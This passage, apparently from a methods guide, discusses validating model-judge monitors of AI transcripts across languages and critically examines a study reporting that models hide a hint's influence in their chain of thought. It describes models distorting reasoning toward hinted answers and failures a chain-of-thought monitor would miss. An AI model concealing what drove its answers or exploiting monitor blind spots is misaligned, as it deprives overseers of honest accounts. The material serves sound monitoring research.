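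Back-translation can also make a text clearer than the Swahili. Translation systems tend to produce fluent text, so one may guess the meaning of a garbled Swahili sentence and state it clearly in English. The judge then flags the English version, and the result matches the first row of the table, which wrongly suggests that the judge overlooked plain evidence in Swahili. Translation can also remove clumsy wording that caused a false alarm. The added clarity helps if the team will always translate before monitoring. If the monitor will read Swahili directly, its performance will look better on back-translated text than it is in use.

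The second translation can also soften an insult or a confession, and it may hide the language switches that some models make while reasoning. Repeating the translation with another system helps find these cases.

### What agreement shows

Disagreement between languages is easier to interpret than agreement. If the translation preserved the correct label and the judge flags a transcript in English but not in Swahili, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, even if the correct label is unknown. The rate of disagreement therefore sets a minimum for the judge's error rate. If the verdicts differ on 12% of transcripts, one of the two verdicts on each of those is wrong, so the average error rate across the two languages is at least 6%.

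Agreement is also informative if two judges make independent mistakes, because they will rarely make the same one, so a verdict they share is probably right. But the mistakes may not be independent, since language models learn from much of the same text, and a single model judging in two languages applies the same idea of misbehaviour in both. The table compares two invented pairs of judges, in which every judge is 90% accurate.

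| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges right | 81% | 88% |
| Both judges wrong | 1% | 8% |
| Judges disagree | 18% | 4% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong | 1.2% | 8.3% |

The pair with shared mistakes agrees more often, but its agreed verdicts are about seven times as likely to be wrong.

Real judges do seem to repeat mistakes from one language to another, as the one in Al Sahili and colleagues' study did. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* also found consistency without accuracy when it compared eight prompting methods on translation and summaries. Asking judges to translate first gave the second most consistent scores across languages, but the lowest average correlation with human ratings. The low correlation is partly understandable, because many of the ratings concerned translation quality, and translating a clumsy sentence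 into English can remove the clumsiness that people had marked down. The method could do better for a monitor, which is supposed to ignore clumsiness.

Judges from different developers are less likely to share mistakes than judges from the same developer, such as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2. Adding transcripts with planted misbehaviour also helps, because if the judges agree that one of these is "benign", the team knows they are wrong. The team shouldn't limit human review to the transcripts on which the judges disagree. In the second column of the table, this would correct the 4 disagreements in every 100 transcripts but leave all 8 shared mistakes in place.

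## Checking the judge against human labels

Judges that share a mistake can agree with each other in every language, so people have to read the transcripts too. A team can use their labels to measure the monitor's sensitivity and specificity in each language, then correct its flag rate. But these labels are expensive. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) paid Rwandan clinicians about $9.17 for each medical answer they rated, 75 times the cost of the most expensive model judge.

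### Who labels, and which text

The labels should describe the text that the monitor reads. If the monitor reads Swahili, fluent Swahili readers should label the Swahili text. Labels carried over from an English original may no longer fit the translation. If the model wrote the Swahili itself, people who label an English translation will miss any evidence lost in translation.

Labellers also need to know whose rules apply. In the exercise that Vij and colleagues report, the Cantonese prompts used the Hong Kong dialect, but the labelling followed the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether models would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada.

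Annotators should not see the monitor's verdict before they label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the judge's verdict on the labelling form and acknowledges that this pulls people towards it. In the exercise reported by Seah and colleagues, annotators could also consult the judges' verdicts. Agreement figures from such studies are probably too high.

Human annotators and the monitor should use the same definitions. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, 18 bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 model outputs using guidelines that mirrored the judge's prompt. Comparing labels made this way tests whether the judge applies the rubric correctly, but it can't reveal a bad rubric. A Cantonese annotator, for example, had to accept an answer that explained how to make fake-news videos of a public figure, because the answer included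 a warning. The annotator thought the rule was questionable, but a judge that accepted the answer would still have counted as correct.

### How many transcripts of each class

Misbehaviour is usually rare, so a random sample contains few examples of it. If 10% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, 200 random ones include about 20. A monitor that flags 18 of those 20 has a sensitivity of 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. With 100 misbehaving transcripts and the same sensitivity, the interval would run from 0.83 to 0.94.

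A team that planted the misbehaviour knows which transcripts contain it and can collect 100 examples directly. With transcripts from real use, the team has to label samples of the flagged and unflagged ones separately and weight the results. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and the monitor flags 900 of these and 450 benign ones. The 8,650 unflagged transcripts then include 100 missed cases. People who label a sample of 400 unflagged transcripts will find about 5 missed cases, each representing about 22 in the full set. If by chance they find only 2, the team will estimate a sensitivity of 95%, and if they find 8, it will estimate 84%.

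Labelling only the flagged transcripts takes much less work, but it gives only the monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are right. It does not show how much misbehaviour the monitor missed.

### When people disagree

Williams and colleagues had two clinicians independently rate each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as clarity and possible harm. The clinicians then discussed any ratings more than one point apart, led by a third clinician. The researchers dropped 18 of the 524 question-and-answer pairs because the clinicians still disagreed. Dropping the hardest cases tends to make a judge look more accurate than it will be in use. The researchers also didn't record how the discussions changed the ratings, so we can't tell how much the clinicians disagreed at first.

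In *IndicSafe*, a senior reviewer decided the final labels. Either method works for a monitor if the team first saves each annotator's independent labels and reports the unresolved cases. Individual annotators can also be inconsistent, and some in the exercise by Vij and colleagues changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Most languages in that exercise had few annotators, and Farsi had only one, so agreement on the Farsi labels couldn't be measured.

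### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, here the human annotators and the monitor. It has the same formula as Fleiss' kappa in the previous section, (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where P is the share of transcripts that both label the same way and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. However, Pₑ uses each rater's own flag rate instead of one overall rate. If people label 10% of transcripts as misbehaving and the monitor flags 13.5%, then Pₑ = 0.10 × 0.135 + 0.90 × 0.865 = 0.792.

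Like Fleiss' kappa and raw agreement, it changes with how common misbehaviour is. The table compares perfect human labels with a monitor whose sensitivity is fixed at 0.90 and specificity at 0.95.

| Transcripts with misbehaviour | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 79.2% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 0.25 |

As misbehaviour becomes rarer, raw agreement rises and kappa falls sharply, even though the monitor is equally good in every row. A lower kappa in Swahili than in English may therefore only mean that the Swahili sample contains less misbehaviour. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common misbehaviour is, so the team should report them for each language alongside any kappa.

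The clinicians' ratings may show a similar effect. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, averaged only 0.32 between two clinicians. This is surprisingly low, given that the clinicians had discussed their ratings until they were within one point of each other. Perhaps most of the ratings fell in a narrow range, which would raise chance agreement as rare misbehaviour does. Kappa averaged 0.53 between two model judges and 0.22 between a model and a clinician.

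Correlations can also mislead because they ignore a constant shift in the scores. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) compared a judge with three experts on how well models resist dangerous requests and how harmful their answers are when they comply. The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. But its scores were 23.8 and 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale, so the researchers use it only to rank models. A monitor with a similar shift could rank transcripts well and still flag far too many at a threshold that people chose.

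### Could the judge replace one of the annotators?

When human annotators disagree with each other, a judge can't be expected to agree with all of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) instead tests whether the judge matches the group about as well as one of its members does.

The test needs at least three annotators who label the same items. It leaves out one annotator and compares that person's labels, and the judge's, with those of the remaining annotators. On each item, whichever matches the others better scores a point, and both score if they tie. Suppose the judge scores a point on 88 of 100 transcripts and the annotator on 92. The judge is 4 percentage points behind, which may be acceptable because it is much cheaper. The team sets a margin in advance, say 15 percentage points, and the judge wins the comparison if a significance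 test shows that its shortfall is smaller than the margin. The test then leaves out each of the other annotators in turn, and the judge passes if it wins at least half of the comparisons.

The test assumes that the other annotators are a good standard. If they all share a misunderstanding, a judge that reads the transcripts correctly can fail. The test can also pass a useless judge when misbehaviour is rare in the sample. Suppose three annotators agree perfectly on 100 transcripts, 5 of which contain misbehaviour. A judge that never flags anything matches the annotators on 95 transcripts, while each annotator matches the others on all 100. With a margin of 15 points, the judge passes. To avoid this, a team should run the test separately on misbehaving and benign transcripts, in every language where it will use the monitor.

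### Transcripts with more than one reasonable label

People may also disagree because the rubric allows more than one answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. If the rubric doesn't mention partial compliance, for example, an agent that starts a malicious task and then stops to ask a question might reasonably count as either misbehaving or benign. When annotators must choose one label, their choice partly reflects how they break the tie. Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting them select every label they consider reasonable.

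This can change which judge looks better. In a hypothetical set of 200 transcripts, 160 have one right label, and either label is reasonable for the other 40.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 160 clear transcripts | 152 | 140 |
| Matches people's forced choice on the other 40 | 10 | 32 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 81% | 86% |
| Gives a reasonable label | 96% | 90% |

Judge 2 wins on forced choices because it breaks ties the way people do, even though it makes more real mistakes.

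The method assumes that annotators can recognise a reasonable label they wouldn't choose themselves. An annotator who selects both labels to save effort makes it too easy for the judge to match the human labels. The team must also decide whether the monitor should flag ambiguous transcripts for investigation. If there are many of them, a more precise rubric may be the safer response.

Ties may affect some languages more than others. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* cites an earlier finding, across nine languages, that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed. The tendency was strongest in lower-resource languages and those that don't use the Latin alphabet.

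### Why validation in English does not carry over

The same survey examined 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but not always in the languages where they used it. One judge rated dialogue coherence in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but its developers had compared it with human ratings only in English. In another paper, researchers used GPT-4o to judge Nepali text without any human labels, citing earlier work on the languages the model covers.

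In the joint government exercise in January 2026, the rate at which the judge disagreed with human annotators varied by language. Vij and colleagues report that their verdicts on whether an answer was acceptable differed 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in the other four languages, including English and Swahili. Japanese and French are well-resourced languages, so a team couldn't have predicted this order from the amount of text available. The annotators and some of the prompts also differed between languages, so the judge's language ability isn't the only possible explanation.

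The Farsi results show one way a judge that works in English can fail in another language. English refusals usually began with "I cannot", while Farsi refusals often began with an explanation. The judge recognised a Farsi refusal only if it came at the beginning of the response. Checking the judge against English labels could hardly have revealed this problem, because so few English refusals begin with an explanation.

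In the Rwandan study, the gap between model and human ratings on the five-point scale was 0.24 points larger in Kinyarwanda than in English for MedGemma, which became more lenient, and 0.12 larger for GPT-5, which became harsher. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.13 smaller. However, the clinicians rated 416 answers in English and a different 108 in Kinyarwanda, so differences between the answers may explain part of these changes. All five judges also gave nearly every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, a point on which the clinicians disagreed.

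### Precision in Urdu and Spanish

In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, from April 2026, GPT-5.2 judged the reasoning that a small model wrote while translating 30 English sentences into Urdu and 30 into Spanish. Three bilingual annotators per language then checked the steps that the judge had flagged as mistaken. They confirmed 176 of 189 flags in Urdu (93.1% precision), but only 29 of 58 in Spanish (50.0%). The judge seems to do better in Urdu, which is surprising because Urdu has fewer resources than Spanish.

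But precision also depends on how common errors are. The annotators found major errors in 28 of the 30 Urdu translations and in only 5 of the Spanish ones, so the Urdu reasoning probably contained many more real mistakes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 95% if half the items contain errors, but 49% if only 5% do. So the Urdu and Spanish figures could differ almost as much as they do even if the judge were equally good in both languages.

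The judge was probably also stricter in Spanish than in Urdu. The annotators rejected 22 Spanish flags outright but only 3 Urdu ones, although the reasoning was about equally long in both languages. In some of the rejected flags, the judge objected to reasonable word choices or applied stricter grammar rules than a native speaker would. Because the annotators saw only flagged steps, the judge's sensitivity is unknown in both languages.

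### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A team that knows a monitor's sensitivity and specificity can estimate how common misbehaviour really is. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. Let θ be the true share of transcripts with misbehaviour, and let Se and Sp be the sensitivity and specificity. The flags consist of correct flags and false alarms, so the flag rate p is

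p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms with θ gives

p = (Se + Sp − 1) × θ + (1 − Sp)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1)

In the example below, 10% of transcripts contain misbehaviour in both languages, but the monitor is worse in Swahili.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Correct flags | 0.10 × 0.90 = 9% | 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% |
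| False alarms | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5% | 0.90 × 0.15 = 13.5% |
| Flag rate | 13.5% | 20.5% |
| Corrected rate | 0.085/0.85 = 10% | 0.055/0.55 = 10% |

By the uncorrected rates, the model appears to misbehave about one and a half times as often in Swahili as in English. The correction removes this difference, but only if it uses the judge's error rates measured in Swahili. With the English error rates, the corrected Swahili rate would be (0.205 − 0.05)/0.85 = 18.2%, so the false difference between the languages would grow from 7 to 8.2 percentage points.

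### Uncertainty in the error rates

The team has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels, and errors in these estimates carry over into the corrected rate. If the labels put the Swahili specificity at 0.82 instead of 0.85, the corrected rate falls from 10% to 4.8%. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀]/(Se + Sp − 1)²

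where n is the number of transcripts the monitor scored, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled misbehaving and benign transcripts. With 2,000 scored transcripts and 100 labelled ones of each class per language, the 95% interval is 10% ± 4.9 points in English and 10% ± 12.0 in Swahili. The Swahili interval is wider because the lower specificity is harder to estimate precisely and because the denominator is smaller. The two effects are about equally large. The difference between the languages is zero, give or take 13 points, so the team can't conclude that the model behaves equally well in both.

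Scoring more transcripts would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly all transcripts are benign and can produce false alarms, so errors in the specificity affect the estimate far more than errors in the sensitivity. Labelling 30 misbehaving and 170 benign transcripts instead of 100 of each would reduce the Swahili margin from 12.0 to 9.8 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose this split adaptively. But the best split for estimating how common misbehaviour is leaves few misbehaving transcripts for measuring how much the monitor misses.

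Simulation can also produce the interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge decided whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It had a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled the 82 papers, drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random around the measured values, and applied the correction. The interval was the middle 95% of the results. The researchers resampled whole papers because comments on the same paper are related. A team with several transcripts of the same task should likewise resample whole tasks.

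The correction can also return impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one dataset was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged none of the conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With a flag rate of zero, the corrected rate can't be positive, however many defects there are.

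Confidence intervals don't protect against using the formula for the wrong quantity. The formula corrects the rate at which a judge gives a label, not the judge's accuracy. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to judges' accuracies, and 30 of the 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. For 28 of those 30, the whole interval was above 100%. If a judge is right with probability q on both classes, entering q as the rate gives (2q − 1)/(2q − 1) = 1 for any q above one half, so values around or above 100% are unsurprising.

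The correction also assumes the monitor has the same error rates on the labelled transcripts as on the rest. Sensitivity measured on blatant, planted misbehaviour will be too high for subtle cases, so the corrected rate will be too low. Error rates measured on translated transcripts may not apply to text the model wrote in Swahili.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the monitor scores both the sample and the rest:

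estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (monitor's rate on the rest − monitor's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find misbehaviour in 11% of 200 randomly chosen Swahili transcripts, while the monitor flags 22% of the same transcripts and 20.5% of 2,000 others. The difference in flag rates suggests that the sample contained slightly more misbehaviour than usual. The corrected estimate is 11 + λ(20.5 − 22), which gives 9.5% when λ = 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a refined version, PPI++, that chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, with a smaller λ for a worse monitor. Here the best value is about 0.28, and the estimate is 10.6%.

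The table compares the expected 95% margins for the two monitors from the Rogan–Gladen example, with 200 human labels and 2,000 other transcripts in each language.

| Method | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 labels of each class | ±4.9 points | ±12.0 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, 30 misbehaving and 170 benign | ±4.1 | ±9.8 |
| Human labels alone, random sample | ±4.2 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | ±3.5 | ±5.7 |
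| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±2.9 | ±3.8 |

In Swahili, the monitor adds little to the 200 human labels, and relying on it fully gives a worse estimate than leaving it out. The Rogan–Gladen estimate has the widest margins of error because it uses the labels only to measure the monitor's errors and does not use the amount of misbehaviour people found in a random sample.

Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled sample to be random and to come from the same model and language as the unlabelled data. Evaluating another model therefore requires new labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that Rogan–Gladen can reuse the old labels if the monitor's error rates are the same for both models. Those rates may differ if one model hides its misbehaviour better or writes clumsier Swahili. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so any mistake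 shared by all the annotators stays in the estimate.

### What a corrected rate leaves open

A corrected rate can be accurate even if the monitor doesn't detect misbehaviour. The clumsy-text monitor from earlier flags 60% of misbehaving transcripts and 30% of benign ones because their wording is clumsy, so its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity is 0.70. If 10% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, it flags 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 33% of them, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.33 − 0.30)/0.30 = 10%, which is the true rate.

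Suppose the translation system gets slightly worse, so that 64% of misbehaving and 34% of benign transcripts are clumsy. The flag rate rises to 37%, and with the old error rates the corrected rate becomes (0.37 − 0.30)/0.30 = 23%. The estimated rate of misbehaviour more than doubles, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. New labels would fix the estimate until the translations changed again. The labels show how often the monitor is wrong on the current transcripts. To find out whether it responds to misbehaviour or to wording, the team has to vary the two separately.

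## A case examined: monitoring model reasoning in 13 languages

*The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, by Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, claims that monitoring itself breaks down when the language changes, which makes it a good case for these tests. The researchers gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in 13 languages, and each prompt contained a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model chose that answer, they checked whether its chain of thought honestly revealed the hint's influence. In models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, it failed to do so 95.9% of the time on average, a figure the researchers call the deception rate. Models that conceal the hint would produce such a figure, but so could the way the study selects and labels the chains of thought.

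### The hints and the labels

The correct answer in the study's setup is A, but the hint points to C. The simple hint does this directly. The complex hint presents the correct answer as the letter for (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder after dividing K + Q by 4, where A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3. It gives no values for K and Q.

In one printed example, Qwen3-32B ranks five chemicals by reactivity and correctly arrives at A. It then turns to the hint, notes that the prompt doesn't define K or Q, and sets both to 1. The formula gives 2, so it submits C. The researchers count this as deception because the model chose values that led to the hinted answer. They attribute 67% of failures to such "procedural exploitation". In other failures, the model never mentions the hint in its trace and defends C with altered arithmetic or false claims about the subject.

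The study has some controls. It uses two kinds of hint and includes three proprietary models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also checked which wrong answers models switched to under the complex hint. Many switched to B or D, which counts against a simple preference for the letter C.

The study's project page does not state who or what translated the questions, which language the models reasoned in, who or what labelled the traces, or whether native speakers checked the labels, and it lists no limitations. The researchers may have made checks that this summary page leaves out, so it is unclear whether the translation or labelling was faulty.

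### Which runs count

The deception rate covers only the runs in which a model chose C, and the reasons for choosing C can differ by language. A model that understands a question well in English may choose C only because of the hint. If it can barely follow the question in Swahili, it may guess, and a quarter of random guesses will be C. The hint didn't influence those guesses, but a labeller could see that the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint and wrongly conclude that the model was hiding its influence.

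The remedy is to run the same questions without the hint. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, sets out the method behind OpenAI's intervention tests. It uses this comparison to find the minimum share of hinted answers that the hint caused. The true share can be higher because the hint also causes some answers that the model would otherwise have given by chance. The paper therefore recommends questions on which the model rarely gives the hinted answer without the hint, such as open-ended ones.

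In the invented example below, every model that follows the hint writes that it did so. The hint causes exactly the minimum number of C answers, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Runs choosing C without a hint | 10% | 25% |
| Runs choosing C with a hint | 60% | 35% |
| C answers caused by the hint | 50 of 60 | 10 of 35 |
| C answers that would have occurred anyway | 10 of 60 | 25 of 35 |
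| "Deception rate" if silence counts as concealment | 17% | 71% |

No model hides anything here, yet the deception rate is four times as high in Swahili.

Onyame and colleagues report that, under the complex hint, fewer answers generally shift to C in low-resource languages and more shift to B or D. Their project page doesn't give the share of runs that chose C without a hint, so the size of this problem is unknown. The problem affects only traces that never mention the hint, not those that openly use the formula.

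### Rates near the maximum

The average rate is 95.9%, so no language can be more than 4.1 points worse than average. Most combinations of model and language were close to the maximum. If the rate is also that high in English, the study shows that models generally fail to disclose hints, but it provides little evidence about whether changing the language makes this worse.

A labeller that calls almost everything deceptive would produce the same pattern. For example, it might correctly label 99% of deceptive traces but only 10% of honest ones, while the true deception rate is 50% in English and 80% in Swahili.

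English: 0.50 × 0.99 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 94.5%

Swahili: 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 97.2%

The measured rates average about 95.9%, and a true difference of 30 points shrinks to 2.7 points. Nothing suggests that the study's labeller was this bad, but the average doesn't rule it out. Testing the labeller on traces known to be honest would rule it out or confirm it, by showing how often the labeller accepts them.

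A better comparison would use a question that more traces could pass, for example whether the trace mentions the hint at all.

### Traces that mention the hint

A trace can fail the study's test and still be easy to monitor. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was applying the instruction, that K and Q were undefined, and that it had to choose values for them. A reader can see from this that the final answer came from the hint. The labeller objected that the calculation is not a sound reason for C.

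That objection concerns faithfulness, or whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a given property of the model's behaviour, and argue that it doesn't require a faithful trace. If the property is "the hint influenced the answer", a monitor could judge Qwen3-32B's case correctly.

Of the traces that chose C, 95.9% failed. If 67% of those failures involve a manipulated procedure, as the published figures indicate, then roughly 0.67 × 95.9 = 64% of the traces that chose C mention the hint but count as deceptive. Adding the 4.1% that passed gives 68% in which a monitor could see that the hint played a part. This estimate assumes that the 67% and the 95.9% describe the same runs, which is uncertain because only the complex hint has a procedure to manipulate.

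Other failures are hard to detect from the chain of thought. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B calculated a planet's relative size as 0.32, which matches option A, rejected the hint as nonsense and settled on A. Its final output repeated 0.32 but gave the answer as C, which was about 0.39. A monitor given only the chain of thought would have no reason to flag this run. With the question and the final output as well, it could detect that the number and the letter didn't match. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors with access to everything generally did best.

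### Confusion or deception?

The complex hint may confuse models without making them deceptive. Suppose 1,000 runs try to follow it and pick values for K and Q at random. About 250 will land on each letter. The 250 that land on C count towards the deception rate, as if the model had invented values to justify the hinted answer. The other 750 also used invented values but aren't counted. If models are only confused, the hint should produce about equal numbers of extra Bs, Cs and Ds. Answers in low-resource languages shift towards B and D, as we would expect if confusion is more common there.

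A natural way to fill in the missing values is to continue the mapping through the alphabet. This gives K = 10 and Q = 16, so K + Q = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 and leads to C. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried this first. A model that stopped there would have followed the instruction correctly and explained its answer accurately.

Confusion alone doesn't explain Haiku's next steps well. It had already worked out that A was correct when it tried three more ways of defining K and Q, which gave D, A and C. It rejected the one that gave A, saying it didn't match the expected letter, even though A was Haiku's own answer. It then cited the two that gave C as support for C.

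The models may also have misunderstood the purpose of the hint. Both Qwen3-32B and Haiku called it an "answer-encoding" instruction, as if they had been told to report their answer in code. A translator could make this misreading more likely by changing "the correct answer is the letter obtained from" to "write the correct answer as the letter obtained from". A model that answered C would then be trying to follow a formatting rule without claiming that C is correct.

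Models become more confused when they reason in some languages. Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, gave models questions in nine languages other than English and had them reason either in English or in the language of the question. Reasoning in the question's language lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics by 28.8% on average. In a 70-billion-parameter model, output failures such as endless repetition rose from 0.7% to 11.3% of errors. In Telugu, misunderstood concepts rose from 14% to 28% of errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the errors, and native speakers validated its classifications.

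*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that poor reasoning is a large part of the problem. In its experiment on school mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model solved 26% of the Swahili problems using its own Swahili traces, but 87% when the researchers replaced these with the traces it had written for the same problems in Chinese. When the questions were in English, the model solved 33% with the Swahili traces and only 35% when those traces were translated into English. So the content of the Swahili traces was worse, and not just harder for the model to read.

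This matters most for traces that support C with bad arithmetic or false facts. The model may have distorted its reasoning to fit the hint, or it may have made an ordinary mistake. Guan and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in a test where models have a reason to fail on purpose. For an individual wrong answer, they can't tell whether the model hid an intention to fail or made a mistake.

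They give the monitor some traces written with the intervention and some written without it, and tell it in both cases that the model received the intervention. A team could run the same control on wrong answers to the study's questions, telling the labeller that the model received a hint in every case. If the labeller applies the label "altered arithmetic" just as often to traces written without a hint, most of what it labels this way is ordinary error.

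The simple hint requires no calculation, so confusion over K and Q can't explain deception under it. The main doubts with this hint are whether it caused the answer and whether the labeller judged the trace correctly.

### Evidence that doesn't need a labeller

Onyame and colleagues also looked inside the models to track how strongly each one favoured each answer letter as it wrote. They report that models often committed to C within the first 15% of their output. The detailed results are for GPT-OSS-120B. With the simple hint, C became dominant early in runs that ended in C. With the complex hint, A sometimes rose first and C overtook it later.

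This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's ability to read Swahili, and it gives good reason to think the simple hint influenced answers. It doesn't show that the model concealed the influence, because a hint the model openly disclosed could have the same effect. Early support for C also doesn't always mean the model has settled on C, since A and C also competed in some runs that ended in A. Runs without a hint would show how much of the early support for C comes from the hint.

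Zhao and colleagues avoid labellers altogether, because judges can be biased across languages. They use questions with known answers and record whether the final answer changes. They altered the traces in two ways:

- **Truncation:** they removed the first, middle or last third of the trace. If the model still gives the same answer, it may not have needed the missing reasoning.
- **Error injection:** they changed a number in the last sentence. If the model's answer follows the wrong number, the answer depends on at least that part of the trace.

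A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gave the planted wrong number as its answer 12% of the time in English, 43% in German and 60% in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English, although the figure for a 70-billion-parameter model was 24% in English and only 7% in Chinese. Their conclusion does not necessarily contradict the claim that traces are especially misleading in low-resource languages, because the two studies measure different things. A model can copy the last number it wrote and still fail to mention a hint in the prompt.

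Measures that need no labeller can still depend on language ability. After error injection, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 56 percentage points of accuracy in German and only 3 in Swahili. But it had solved only about 5% of the Swahili problems before the injection, so its accuracy could fall by at most about 5 points. Near-maximum deception rates limit the other comparison in a similar way. The problems also came from MGSM, in which Peter and colleagues found translation errors. Comparing each model with itself on the same problem reduces the effect of those errors but doesn't remove it.

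### Legibility and intervention tests

In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues proposed a legibility score from 0 to 4 that measures how easily the person who wrote the prompt could follow the reasoning unaided. A trace written entirely in another language gets 0, even if it is perfectly clear. In one of their examples, an English question about a triangle receives a complete explanation in German, which scores 0 for legibility but 4 for coverage (whether all the necessary reasoning is there). Emmons and colleagues chose this rule because they think a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language.

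However, the rule makes the score unsuitable for comparing languages, because many models reason in English by default. When Zhao and colleagues told a 70-billion-parameter model to think in Swahili, only 6% of its reasoning was in Swahili. When they supplied a Swahili sentence to start the reasoning, the share rose to 90%. The traces without that opening sentence would get very low legibility scores, even though a monitor that reads English might interpret them better than the traces with it.

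For the same reason, we need to know which language the models in the 13-language study reasoned in. If they answered Swahili questions with English reasoning, a labeller's poor Swahili can't explain the deception rate.

Emmons and colleagues compute the legibility score only on traces that led to correct answers, so that the model's confusion doesn't lower it. Every failure in the 13-language study ends in a wrong answer, so the score would exclude all of them and can't be used to confirm or refute the study's result.

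The intervention tests by Guan and colleagues come closer to the study's question. Their score for a monitor is

score = S × √(N₀ × N₁)

N₀ is the share of no-hint runs that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. N₁ is the same share for runs where the model saw the hint but didn't give the hinted answer. S is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags, divided by the minimum share that the hint must have caused, and is capped at 1. If the hint caused at least 60 of 85 hinted answers, or 71%, and the monitor flags 60% of the 85, S is 0.60/0.71 = 0.85. With N₀ = 0.99 and N₁ = 0.91, the score is 0.81.

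A monitor could score well by flagging every trace that mentions the hint and gives the hinted answer, even when the model reached that answer independently. Guan and colleagues wrote traces of such independent answers by hand, and their monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, rarely flagged them. The study's labeller needs a similar check, using traces that mention the hint and draw on it honestly.

The intervention score still depends on how well the monitor understands the language of the trace. Guan and colleagues point out that even a faithful trace in French is unmonitorable if the monitor doesn't understand French.

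| Measure | What it records | Does it depend on a judge's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception rate (Onyame and colleagues) | Whether the trace honestly reveals the hint's influence | Yes |
| Answer-letter probabilities (Onyame and colleagues) | When the model starts to favour C | No |
| Truncation and error injection (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether the answer changes with the trace | No |
| Legibility and coverage (Emmons and colleagues) | Whether the user could follow the reasoning and reach the answer | Yes |
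| Intervention tests (Guan and colleagues) | Whether the hint changes answers, and whether a monitor notices | Only for what the monitor notices |

### Controls that would decide the matter

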